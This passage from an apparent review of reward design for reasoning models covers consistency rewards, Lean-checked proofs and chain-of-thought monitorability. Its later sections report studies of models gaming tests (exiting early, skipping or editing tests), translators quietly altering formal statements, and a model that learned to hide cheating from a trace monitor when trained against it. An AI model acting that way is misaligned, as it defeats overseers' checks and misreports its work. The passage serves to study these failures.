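| Wrong | Different wrong choice | 0 | 0 |

The penalty for inconsistency after a right first answer is only 0.1, half the size of a separate bonus for right answers of moderate length. The reward changes more for responses like C, which earn 0.9 instead of nothing if their trace produces the right answer on the second attempt. Training therefore discourages their reasoning less. This fits the finding that most mismatches combine sound reasoning with a wrong answer.

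Compared with GRPO, the method raised average accuracy from 61.5% to 63.7% on three video benchmarks and from 58.3% to 59.8% on two math benchmarks. Huang and colleagues compared reward values on MMVU, one of the three video benchmarks, so the 65.6% accuracy they reported on it is probably a little too high. But every setting they tried scored at least 62.9%, above GRPO's 60.8%.

The best setting includes a reward of 0.3 for repeating the same wrong choice. Accuracy on MMVU fell to 64.3% without this reward and to 62.9% when it was raised to 0.5. Huang and colleagues think a small reward helps by encouraging coherent traces while the answer check steers the model towards the right ones. With this reward, a consistently wrong response can also earn more than an inconsistent one.

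### Why a small consistency reward can have a large effect

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *OS-Oracle*, gave consistency a much smaller weight. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to check the actions of an AI agent that operates a computer. The model reads the task, the screen and the proposed action, writes a reason, and concludes Yes or No. With GRPO, the reason sometimes supported the action while the verdict rejected it. Their method, Consistency-Preserving GRPO, uses the reward

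R = 0.9 · accuracy + 0.05 · format + 0.05 · consistency

To score consistency, a program counts approving words in the reason, such as "valid" and "relevant", and disapproving ones, such as "incorrect" and "error". If the counts are equal, the model Qwen3-8B reads the reason and gives its own verdict. The consistency score is 1 if the result matches the verdict that came with the reason and 0 otherwise.

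Consistency rose from 90.51% with GRPO to 99.59%, while accuracy fell from 66.12% to 65.31%, a difference of six examples out of 738. The training reward and the evaluation used the same word count, so the model may have partly learned to use the expected words. The experiment shows that a simple rule can nearly eliminate the mismatches it detects, but it doesn't show that the reasons improved.

A weight of 0.05 can still matter because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group. Suppose all four verdicts in a group are right, but one contradicts its reason. The accuracy rewards are equal, so they don't affect the advantages. The contradictory response gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58, the same as under an answer check if one response were wrong and three were right.

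The same thing happens when all four verdicts are wrong. If two of them match their reasons, those two have an advantage of +1 and the other two have −1, so training reinforces consistent mistakes. GRPO-CARE avoids this because it gives its bonus only to correct answers.

### Sums, averages and products

The insurance example shows how the method of combining scores affects training. Each response gets three scores, each 1 or 0, for a correct answer, valid steps and support. The table gives the combined score, with the GRPO advantage in brackets.

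| Reward | A: justified | B: right answer, false step | C: true steps, wrong answer | D: wrong answer that follows from a false step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+1.00) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.00) |
| Answer plus support | 2 (+0.90) | 2 (+0.90) | 0 (−1.51) | 1 (−0.30) |
| Average of all three | 1 (+1.51) | 0.67 (+0.30) | 0.33 (−0.90) | 0.33 (−0.90) |
| Product of all three | 1 (+1.73) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) |

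Adding a score for support to the score for the answer leaves A and B tied, because the conclusion follows from the reasoning in both. Multiplying the two scores also leaves them tied. Support doesn't measure whether the reasoning is valid, so only a score for the steps can separate A from B. Adding support also treats D, which misstates the policy, more leniently than C, which states it correctly.

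Averaging all three scores gives A the highest score, but B still has a positive advantage, so training makes B's false claim about the deadline more likely. Multiplying the scores reinforces only A, but it gives B, C and D the same score even though they fail in different ways.

SAIL-RL is the main test of a product. Shu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro give each trace three marks of 0 or 1:

- **Logic:** the trace sets the problem up correctly and contains no errors in calculation or inference.
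- **Grounding:** no claim contradicts the image, the question or general knowledge.
- **Consistency:** the answer follows from the trace.

The consistency instructions require the judge to ignore whether the reasoning is true. One of their examples is the argument that the sun is blue because it is cold and cold things are blue, which the judge should pass.

The average of the three marks is the thinking score. The full reward is

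R = 0.9 · (judging · thinking · answer) + 0.1 · format

where the judging score is 1 if the model correctly decided whether the question needed written reasoning at all. Shu and colleagues describe the product as a logical AND, meaning that every part must succeed. It isn't quite that strict, because the thinking score is itself an average. If response B failed only the grounding check, it would score two thirds and still have an advantage of +0.58. If it failed the logic check as well, it would score one third, which happens to equal the group's average, so its advantage would be zero. To give B a negative advantage, the reward would have to multiply the three marks instead of averaging them.

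Even this partial gate did better than averaging the judging, thinking and answer scores. MathVision tests mathematics and LogicVista tests logical reasoning, both with images.

| Reward | MathVision | LogicVista |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Average | 46.1% | 60.7% |
| Product | 49.4% | 63.8% |

The average did slightly worse than ignoring the reasoning, probably because a response with a wrong answer could still earn two thirds of the maximum. The differences between the first two rows are small, but the result suggests that adding a reasoning score to the reward can lower accuracy.

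Shu and colleagues also found that marks of 0 or 1 worked better than scores on a continuous scale, by 2.1 points on MathVision and 4.4 on LogicVista. They think a model judge can answer a yes-or-no question more reliably than it can distinguish a 0.7 from a 0.8. Changing the weights of the three marks made little difference.

### Sparse rewards, cost and scale

Multiplying the graders' scores makes successful responses rarer. If a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time but justifies its answer only 5% of the time, a group of 16 responses has a 97% chance of containing a correct answer but only a 56% chance of containing a justified one. Under a strict product, the other 44% of groups would give no training signal. Grader mistakes make this worse. If each of three graders wrongly rejects 10% of sound responses, and their mistakes are independent, about 27% of sound responses receive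 no reward.

Developers can reduce the problem by choosing suitable questions. Shu and colleagues removed the easiest and hardest questions from their mathematics and science data, and first taught the model their format with 400,000 worked examples. They also rewrote multiple-choice questions so that the model had to write its own answer, which makes lucky guesses rarer even before a grader reads the reasoning.

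The extra computation depends mainly on what judges the support. Huang and colleagues' second answer takes a few extra tokens and raised training time from 4.5 to 5.6 GPU hours, or 24%. SAIL-RL needs far more computation. Its reinforcement learning covered 70,000 questions three times with five responses each, or about a million responses, and the judge applies four sets of instructions. Replacing Gemini with a smaller open judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, lowered results by about one point, so the method doesn't depend on the most expensive judge.

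The models in these experiments had 2 to 8 billion parameters and were trained mostly on images and video, where a wrong answer may come from misreading the picture. It is unclear how often larger models contradict their own traces, or whether these rewards would help them. In *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) also rewarded reasoning that supports the answer when they trained a model to spot false assumptions in questions about images. The model improved from 75.9% to 79.5% on their main measure, but it also received fine-tuning and other rewards, so it is unknown how much the reasoning reward contributed.

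Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, provide evidence from text-only models by rewarding consistency without an answer key. They sampled several responses to each question and measured which of the sampled answers the model gave the highest probability after each reasoning step. In correct responses, this was usually the final answer from early on, while in incorrect ones it kept changing for longer. They rewarded responses whose steps favored the final answer early and steadily, and added a bonus for exploration. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way scored 51.2% on MATH, close to the 51.8% it reached with GRPO and an answer key.

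This supports the idea that consistency is evidence of correctness, at least for small models on mathematics. But a model that settles early on a wrong answer earns the same reward, so the method depends on such errors being uncommon. Other researchers test the link between trace and answer more strictly, for example by rewarding traces that the model demonstrably relies on or by checking the inference in the proof language Lean. Some apply consistency scores to safety decisions.

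## The case for requiring reasoning that can be checked as a proof

Methods that reward reasoning for supporting its answer usually use a language model to assess whether the answer follows. This assessment depends on how plausible the argument looks, and an argument can look plausible even when it lacks a condition it needs. Supporters of a stricter standard want the reasoning in a form that a program can check using fixed rules of logic.

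Checking reasoning as a proof tests both validity and support. If the premises are true and every inference passes, the conclusion must be true, no matter who wrote the argument. A model also has less to exploit than it does with a learned step scorer, because confident wording doesn't affect the result.

### What Lean checks

Lean is an open-source programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This checking takes so many steps that people leave it to software. Lean's library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite.

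Here is the insurance claim in Lean:

```
example (day damage : Nat) (pay : Prop)
    (h1 : day = 20) (h2 : damage = 800)
    (rule : day ≤ 30 ∧ damage > 500 → pay) : pay :=
  rule ⟨by omega, by omega⟩
```

The second and third lines contain the premises, and the target, `pay`, follows the last colon. The final line is response A's argument written as a proof. It applies the rule, which has two conditions, and each `by omega` makes Lean work out the arithmetic for one of them. Lean would reject a response that never mentions the deadline, because the first condition, `day ≤ 30`, would remain unproved. It would also reject response B, because no premise supports its claim that the insurer can ignore the deadline.

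### Three paths to a verdict

In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made Lean part of the training reward. Their questions give some facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. In one, Elian is sophisticated and appreciates culture, and the question is whether he has bad taste. The method has four stages:

1. **Translation.** Before training, AI tools turn the facts and rules into Lean premises and the statement into a target, P.
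2. **Three paths.** The model argues for P in a positive path and for "not P" in a negative path. In an unknown path, it considers whether the premises settle neither. Each path ends with a verdict of supported or unsupported, and the first two have space for a Lean proof.
3. **Answer.** The model chooses true, false or unknown.
4. **Checking.** Lean accepts or rejects each proof.

The negative path succeeds for Elian. People who appreciate culture travel, and people who travel become experienced. If Elian is experienced, he can't both lack refinement and be sophisticated, so he doesn't lack refinement. He either lacks refinement or has good taste, so he has good taste. Another premise rules out having both good and bad taste, so he doesn't have bad taste.

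The global reward is a weighted sum of a point for the right answer and a point for the right format. GRPO turns it into an advantage for every token in the response, as usual. Each path then earns its own reward, a weighted sum of up to three points:

- **Judgment:** the path's verdict is right according to the answer key.
- **Proof:** Lean accepts the proof. The unknown path can't earn this point.
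- **Consistency:** the verdict agrees with the final answer. In the positive and negative paths, it must also agree with the outcome of the proof, so a verdict of "supported" with a rejected proof earns nothing here.

VeriLogic compares each path's reward only with the same path in the other responses to that question. This gives a second advantage, which applies only to the tokens inside that path:

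token advantage = global advantage + λ · path advantage

where λ sets the strength of the path rewards. Tokens outside the paths, including the final answer, get only the global advantage.

Suppose the model writes eight responses to the Elian question, all in the right format, and all the weights are 1. The table follows the negative path. (VeriLogic uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven here instead of eight.)

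| Responses | Final answer | Negative path | Path reward | Advantage of the answer | Advantage of the path's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | False (right) | Supported, proof accepted | 3 | +0.54 | +1.48 |
| 2 | False (right) | Supported, proof rejected | 1 | +0.54 | −0.40 |
| 2 | Unknown (wrong) | Unsupported, no proof | 1 | −1.62 | −2.56 |

An answer check would reinforce everything in the two responses in the second row, whereas VeriLogic reinforces their answer but discourages the failed argument for it.

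### What the path rewards added

Chen and colleagues tested three models on 1,700 questions from six benchmarks: MultiLogic, ProofWriter, FOLIO, ProverQA, LogiQA and e-SNLI. At test time, VeriLogic also returned Lean's error messages to the model and let it repair a failed proof up to three times. These are the average accuracies:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Best rival method | VeriLogic | Gain over best rival (points) |
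|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.00% | 92.70% | 94.70% | 96.53% | 1.83 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.70% | 81.03% | 84.06% | 90.44% | 6.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.50% | 61.06% | 62.39% | 67.39% | 5.00 |

Removing parts of the method from Qwen3-8B shows where its accuracy came from:

| Setup | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Questions in ordinary language, no training | 80.70% |
| Questions in Lean, no training | 90.00% |
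| Lean and repairs, no training | 92.64% |
| Lean and GRPO with random rewards | 91.94% |
| Lean and GRPO with the global reward | 92.70% |
| Lean and GRPO with global and path rewards | 93.67% |
| Everything | 96.53% |

Most of the improvement came from translating the questions. The path rewards added 0.97 points, or about 16 questions in 1,700, which could be chance. Random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the gain from GRPO with the global reward, so much of that gain had little to do with which responses were right. VeriLogic's lead for this model depends on the repairs at test time, because without them the trained model was less accurate than the best rival, LogicReward, which uses a theorem prover to score steps.

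The routing experiment gives clearer results. Applying each path's advantage to the whole response lowered accuracy to 90.76%, below GRPO without path rewards. Applying it to random stretches of text gave 86.86%, and swapping the positive and negative paths gave 72.75%. A detailed reward can therefore lower accuracy if it is applied to the wrong part of the text.

The accuracies are hard to generalize for two reasons. Chen and colleagues kept a true or false question only if Lean had accepted a proof of its correct answer, which removed questions whose translation had lost something essential. Right answers also did not always come with a proof. The proof pass rate was 42.3% at the first attempt and 76.4% after repairs.

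### Grading proofs written in ordinary language

Most mathematical arguments are written in prose, and a grader that can read prose can check them without translating them into a formal language. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade such proofs without a reference solution. It gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. Experts graded a sample of proofs, and the grader's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and theirs.

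This reward had the same weakness as an answer check, because the grader could give a flawed proof the right score and support it with made-up criticisms. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score, and multiplied the first grader's reward by the second's mark. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The rise is only weak evidence, though, because the second grader measured it.

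The model that writes the proofs had a related fault. When asked to assess its own work, it tended to call its proofs correct even where the grader easily found flaws. Its new reward covers both the proof and the self-assessment:

R = format · (0.76 · proof score + 0.24 · self-assessment score)

The self-assessment score is the second grader's mark for the quality of the assessment, multiplied by 1 minus the distance between the model's own grade and the grader's. The table gives the highest possible reward in each case.

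| Grader's score for the proof | Model's own grade | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that can't solve a problem now gets a higher reward for admitting it than for claiming its proof is correct. But the reward measures honesty by how closely the model's grade for its own proof matches the grader's. If the grader misses a flaw and gives the proof a 1, a model that points out the flaw and grades itself 0.5 gets at most 0.88, less than if it hadn't mentioned the flaw.

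As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. They ran the grader many times on each proof and had the second grader check any flaws it reported. A proof got full marks only if the second grader confirmed none of these flaws. The automated labels entirely replaced human labels in the last two rounds of training.

The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own grader. The search took a lot of computation, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each, then refining the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues did not test the self-assessment reward separately, so we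 don't know how much it contributed to these results.

### Computer-checked proofs by late 2026

Formal proofs used to be too laborious for most purposes. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) reports that an AI agent using Lean resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each.

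In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that there was a four-page note but no paper. The proof itself was 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean community announced its "full confidence" in the proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). Mathematicians could confirm that the result was correct before anyone had written a readable explanation of why.

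### When the translation changes the question

Lean checks a proof against a formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement matches the original question. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous than a false one, because it can have a valid proof, which Lean will accept. OpenAI released Lean code for about 290 mathematical results in October 2026, and in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

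A model that translates reasoning steps so they can be checked for a reward may also correct errors in them. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took 12,784 valid steps and had a model alter each one to make it invalid. For example, "a > b and b > c, so a > c" might become "a > b and b > c, so c > a". They had eight AI translators write the altered steps in Lean and ran an automatic prover on the results. Because the altered steps are invalid, a successful proof almost certainly means that the translator changed the meaning. In one case, a translator declared an unknown x to be a whole number although the problem required 3ˣ = 5. No whole number satisfies that equation, so the premises contradicted each other and any conclusion could be proved from them.

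All four translators built for this task often corrected errors silently, and the one that was best at translating valid steps did this the most. Cornish and colleagues suspect that training on provable statements caused this. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 did it much less. If the translator repairs errors, a process reward would go to the faulty steps it is supposed to catch.

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for signs that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 deliberately distort formal translations to get a proof, using 303 logic problems. They found no systematic gaming when one model wrote the translation and the proof together. The models usually reported failure when they couldn't find a proof. The results were worse when the two stages were separated. GPT-5 added premises to a translation it was supposed to leave unchanged in 107 of 909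 attempts, most often by assuming the conclusion. DeepSeek-R1 seldom did this, but it mistranslated premises in the first stage. In one case, it wrote in its reasoning trace that a certain reading "would make the theorem trivial", and then chose that reading.

VeriLogic's instructions forbid added premises, and a program can catch them by comparing the two versions. Mistranslated premises are harder to catch because everything after them is consistent. The experiment also used only prompting, and models trained to produce accepted proofs might game the translation more.

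One proposed remedy is to test the translation by its consequences. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) describes a method that derives test statements from the original wording and checks how the formal version relates to each one. The method then compares the results, which the paper calls a fingerprint, with those the original wording should produce. The Lean version of the insurance policy above would fail such a test. It states that a claim meeting both conditions is paid, but not that a claim missing either one is not paid, so it doesn't settle a claim filed on day 40. Judging a translation can also require definitions from elsewhere in a text. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) found that eight models often missed defects or failed to recognize that they lacked the necessary context.

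### A valid proof beside a bad explanation

In VeriLogic, Lean checks the proof but not the prose around it. The consistency reward compares only verdicts, so a model could write that Elian has good taste because travel improves people, add a valid proof that never uses this claim, and receive the full reward. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) describes the same gap in mathematics, where automated search often looks for any proof of the conclusion instead of following the written argument. The paper addresses this by splitting the written proof into segments and formalizing them one by one.

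Another reply is to treat the formal proof as the justification and ignore the prose. This works for someone who only needs to know that the decision follows from the premises, but less well for someone who wants to understand it. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) goes further and calls belief in a result because Lean accepted it "basically an appeal to authority". That is too harsh where anyone can rerun the check, but a customer whose insurer has denied a claim needs reasons in ordinary language, which VeriLogic does not check.

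### Unknown verdicts

A failed search for a proof doesn't show that no proof exists, so two rejected proofs can't establish that the answer is unknown. VeriLogic therefore gives the unknown path credit only for matching the answer key and the final answer. With three possible answers, a model can match the key by luck fairly often.

In principle, an unknown verdict can be proved by describing two situations in which every premise holds, one where the statement is true and one where it is false. For example, under the one-way insurance rule, the insurer could pay a claim filed on day 40 as a favour or refuse it, without breaking the rule either way. Solvers can search for such situations automatically, at least in simple logics.

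### Checking single steps and listing the premises

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) checks each written reasoning step and shows what it assumes. A language model translates the step into logic, and the Z3 solver determines whether it follows from what came before. If it doesn't, the model looks for a missing premise in the question, the source document or common sense. A step fails if it contradicts earlier statements, or if the model can't translate it or find a suitable premise. In the paper's example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the question is whether he qualifies for benefits in 2023. The step "Charlie is at most 18" needs the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. The next step needs the rule that children under 21 who live with a parent qualify.

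Feng and colleagues tested this on traces by Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Task | Traces that pass | Right answers among those that pass | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |

Passing the proof check is good evidence of a right answer in logic but adds little in biomedicine. Rewarding only answers that pass would also exclude 44% of right answers on ProofWriter and more than 80% on tax law. Some of these answers fail because their reasoning contains unsupported steps, the most common reason for failure, but others fail because of how the reasoning was translated into a checkable form.

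The check is still useful for choosing training data. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on traces that passed it scored 51.1% on ProofWriter, compared with 47.3% after training on randomly chosen traces. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) uses a solver directly in reinforcement learning and rewards a step only if it is valid, consistent with earlier steps and not already implied by them. The last condition removes the incentive to pad a trace with restatements. The method beat the best answer-only reward by up to 15.4 points on logic-grid puzzles and 11.4 on law-school admission questions.

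None of these methods can prove that the premises are true, and in many decisions the premises are what people disagree about. An insurer and a customer may accept the same rule but disagree about whether an email counts as filing a claim. VeriCoT at least lists such assumptions so that a person can challenge them. A model judge rejected about 6% of the premises VeriCoT drew from the tax documents and 16% of those it drew from common sense. In moral and medical decisions, much more of the argument depends on premises that people can't settle by consulting a document.

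## The case for leaving the model's private reasoning unscored

Step scores, support checks and proof checks all make the reward depend on the model's written reasoning. Some safety researchers think developers should keep the reasoning trace out of the reward. They argue that an unscored trace is evidence about the model because training has not pushed it to look good. Once a grader scores the trace, the model learns to write reasoning that scores well, and acceptable reasoning becomes weak evidence of how the model decides.

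This objection goes beyond DeepSeek's worry about reward hacking. It would apply even if scoring the trace made the model more accurate, because overseers would lose a way of finding out what the model is doing.

Suppose the insurer's model has learned to pay any claim under $1,000. The table shows three responses to the $800 claim, all with the right decision. One reward checks only the decision, and the other also requires the trace to give approved reasons. The GRPO advantage is in brackets.

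| What drives the decision | Reasons in the trace | Reward for the answer | Reward for answer and trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's conditions | The policy's conditions | 1 (0) | 1 (+0.71) |
| The small amount | The small amount | 1 (0) | 0 (−1.41) |
| The small amount | The policy's conditions | 1 (0) | 1 (+0.71) |

The answer check gives no signal in this group, so the habit persists, but anyone who reads the second trace can spot it. The trace grader discourages the second response and reinforces the third as strongly as the first. Training might then remove the habit or only the mention of it, depending on which is easier to learn.

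### Why a trace can reveal misbehaviour

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) has 41 authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. It gives two reasons to expect useful information in a model's reasoning traces. One is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. When a language model computes a token, information passes through its layers in one direction, so a result from a late layer can return to an early one only as written text. A long enough chain of steps, each depending on the last, must therefore pass through the trace. People can usually understand that text because the model learned to write from human language.

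The other reason is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. This reason is less dependable, since training can change that tendency.

Neither reason guarantees that a trace is complete. A model could write down the harmless part of its reasoning and do the rest internally, and some harmful actions need little reasoning at all. But an outcome reward shapes the trace only through the trace's effect on the answer. Korbak and colleagues compare such a trace to the model's internal activations, which training also leaves unsupervised. The trace can contain things that training penalizes in the model's outputs, such as an intention to cheat.

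An overseer may also not need a fully faithful trace. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) argues that the practical test is monitorability, or whether a reader can use the trace to predict a particular property of the model's behaviour. A trace that omits half of what influenced the model can still reveal that the model is about to cheat.

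### What OpenAI's monitor caught

Baker and colleagues tested this during a real training run at OpenAI. The model, from the same family as o1 and o3-mini, was the company's most advanced at the time. It worked on programming tasks and received a reward when its code passed a set of tests. During training it found two ways to cheat that worked on nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other caused tests to be skipped.

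GPT-4o, a weaker model, was the monitor and was told to look for cheating. In one setup it read only the monitored model's actions and final output, and in the other it also read the trace. A simple text search could identify both hacks afterwards, which gave the researchers reliable labels.

| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both hacks combined | Share of alarms that were one of these hacks |
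|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and output | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, output and trace | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Reading the trace cut the monitor's share of missed hacks from 40% to 5% and made its alarms only slightly less precise. The last column understates precision in both rows because the monitor was looking for any kind of cheating and also flagged other tricks.

The 95% figure applies to two crude and very common hacks, exiting early and skipping tests. OpenAI's staff noticed the early exits at about the same time as the monitor flagged them, but the monitor detected the skipped tests first. The monitor also caught rarer hacks that worked only on particular problems. Baker and colleagues found few hacks that it had missed, but they had not looked for them systematically.

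### What happened when training penalized the reasoning

If a monitor can recognize bad intentions, a developer might use it as a grader. Baker and colleagues tried this on a separate, less advanced model. The model could edit the tests, although its instructions forbade it, and the researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the originals. This measure of cheating did not depend on the model's reasoning trace.

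When the model was rewarded for passing the tests, it cheated steadily more often, and a monitor that read only the trace caught nearly all of the cheating. The researchers then required each response to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. The model produced more genuine solutions and cheated less, but it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it.

Using the same monitor to filter responses did less harm than training against it. At different points in training, the researchers sampled responses to each task until the monitor accepted one, up to a limit of 32. From about a quarter of the way through training, cheating solutions began to pass the filter much more often for the model trained against the monitor, but they stayed rare for the other model. The drawback of filtering is that midway through training, the other model often produced no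 acceptable response in 32 attempts.

Evasion was fairly easy in this experiment because the monitor could not see the model's actions and editing a test takes little reasoning. More complicated cheating might be harder to carry out without leaving signs in the trace. The penalty also had only benefits early in training. A developer could in theory stop then, but the researchers could identify that point only because they had an independent measure of cheating, which most real tasks lack.

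OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) therefore recommends against applying strong optimization pressure to the traces of advanced models, and urges extreme caution even with light pressure. Baker and colleagues use the term "monitorability tax" for the performance a developer gives up by following this advice.

The result is less certain to carry over to the process rewards used in mathematics. Korbak and colleagues also count rewards for valid steps, shorter traces or a particular style as direct supervision, and warn that any of these might make traces less informative. But the OpenAI experiment penalized signs of an intention to cheat, and the model could still earn the reward for cheating if its trace no longer showed them. A model that miscalculates 23 − 20 gains nothing by leaving the mistake out of its trace if it still gets the wrong answer. The risk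 seems greatest where bad reasoning regularly earns the answer reward, as with shortcuts and easily guessed decisions, which are also the cases where people most want to score the reasoning.

### How much pressure it takes

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, built a set of tests to track such damage. Their score is

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

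where the true positive rate is the share of cases with the property in question that the monitor catches, and the true negative rate is the share of other cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 95% of honest work scores 0.86. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

The tests come in three kinds:

- **Intervention:** the researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
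- **Process:** the model solves a problem that has only a few known solution methods, and the monitor must find one of them in the trace.
- **Outcome:** the model does something that can be labelled without reading its trace. If it passes the tests on an impossible programming task, for instance, it must have cheated.

A monitor that read only the trace did much better than one that read only the actions and answer, and longer traces were generally easier to monitor. However, all the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have favoured OpenAI's models in comparisons with those of other companies.

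Guan and colleagues then trained some smaller models in ways meant to make them less monitorable. Rewarding traces that made later actions hard to predict caused a large drop in monitorability. Penalizing any mention of three specific topics lowered it in only one of 13 evaluations. This suggests that narrow pressure may not spread to everything a model writes, but the three topics probably came up too rarely in training for the penalty to have much effect.

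During reinforcement learning on o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, monitorability rose at first and then mostly held steady, with one marked dip for Codex Max. These runs put no intentional pressure on the content or style of the trace, so they support the view that outcome rewards leave traces informative, at least at that scale.

### Accidental exposure at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI found that their training systems had shown traces to graders by mistake. Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed traces in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that the same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) describes two other incidents. An earlier error had exposed traces in under 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly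 near the end of training. Graders had also seen traces from Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues that reading 100 random grader inputs would probably have exposed the larger error. If 8% of inputs contain a trace, the chance that none of 100 random inputs contains one is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had less than a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. To find that error, Redwood Research suggests an automatic test that changes only the trace in a response and checks whether the reward changes.

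The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces out of the reward. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same mistake. It had built an automatic detector for trace grading, run it on past training, and found that some graders had received traces from several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of responses.

OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026) examines OpenAI's two main lines of evidence. First, seeing the trace had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. Second, the score from *Monitoring Monitorability* stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on that score, but it did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4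 Thinking.

The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion and estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too small for either measurement to detect. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected traces, and the grader marked down only those. That would be 1.5% × 0.1% of responses, or 15 in a million. The model might learn to stop mentioning such a goal, while the graders' average scores and a monitorability score based on other behaviour would hardly change.

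Fifteen in a million is not negligible in a very large training run. The review supposes that the run covered ten trillion tokens and that access to the trace changed 1% of the affected grader's scores, too few to notice. The changed scores would then have applied to as many as 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI ran experiments with more trace grading than the released models had received, and certain properties of the traces, such as how confident they sounded, did not change. But rare admissions of bad goals may respond to training at a different rate.

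The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed such admissions at roughly 3%. If it had, the trace would probably still reveal a harmful action while the model was planning it, but it would no longer provide early evidence about the model's goals. The review also depends on trusting OpenAI, which did not publish everything behind its claims.

These incidents are reassuring about small accidents, but they were weak tests of deliberately scoring traces. A grader that happens to see a trace may mostly ignore it, whereas a process reward bases part of every response's score on the trace.

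### Scoring a separate justification

A developer who wants to check the model's reasons without scoring its trace can have the model write two texts. The model first reasons privately, in a text no grader sees. It then writes its decision and a justification for the reader, and the reward depends on this second text. In the insurance case, the second text might be a letter telling the customer how the claim meets both conditions of the policy. A grader could use any of the methods designed for traces to check the letter for truth, support and missing conditions.

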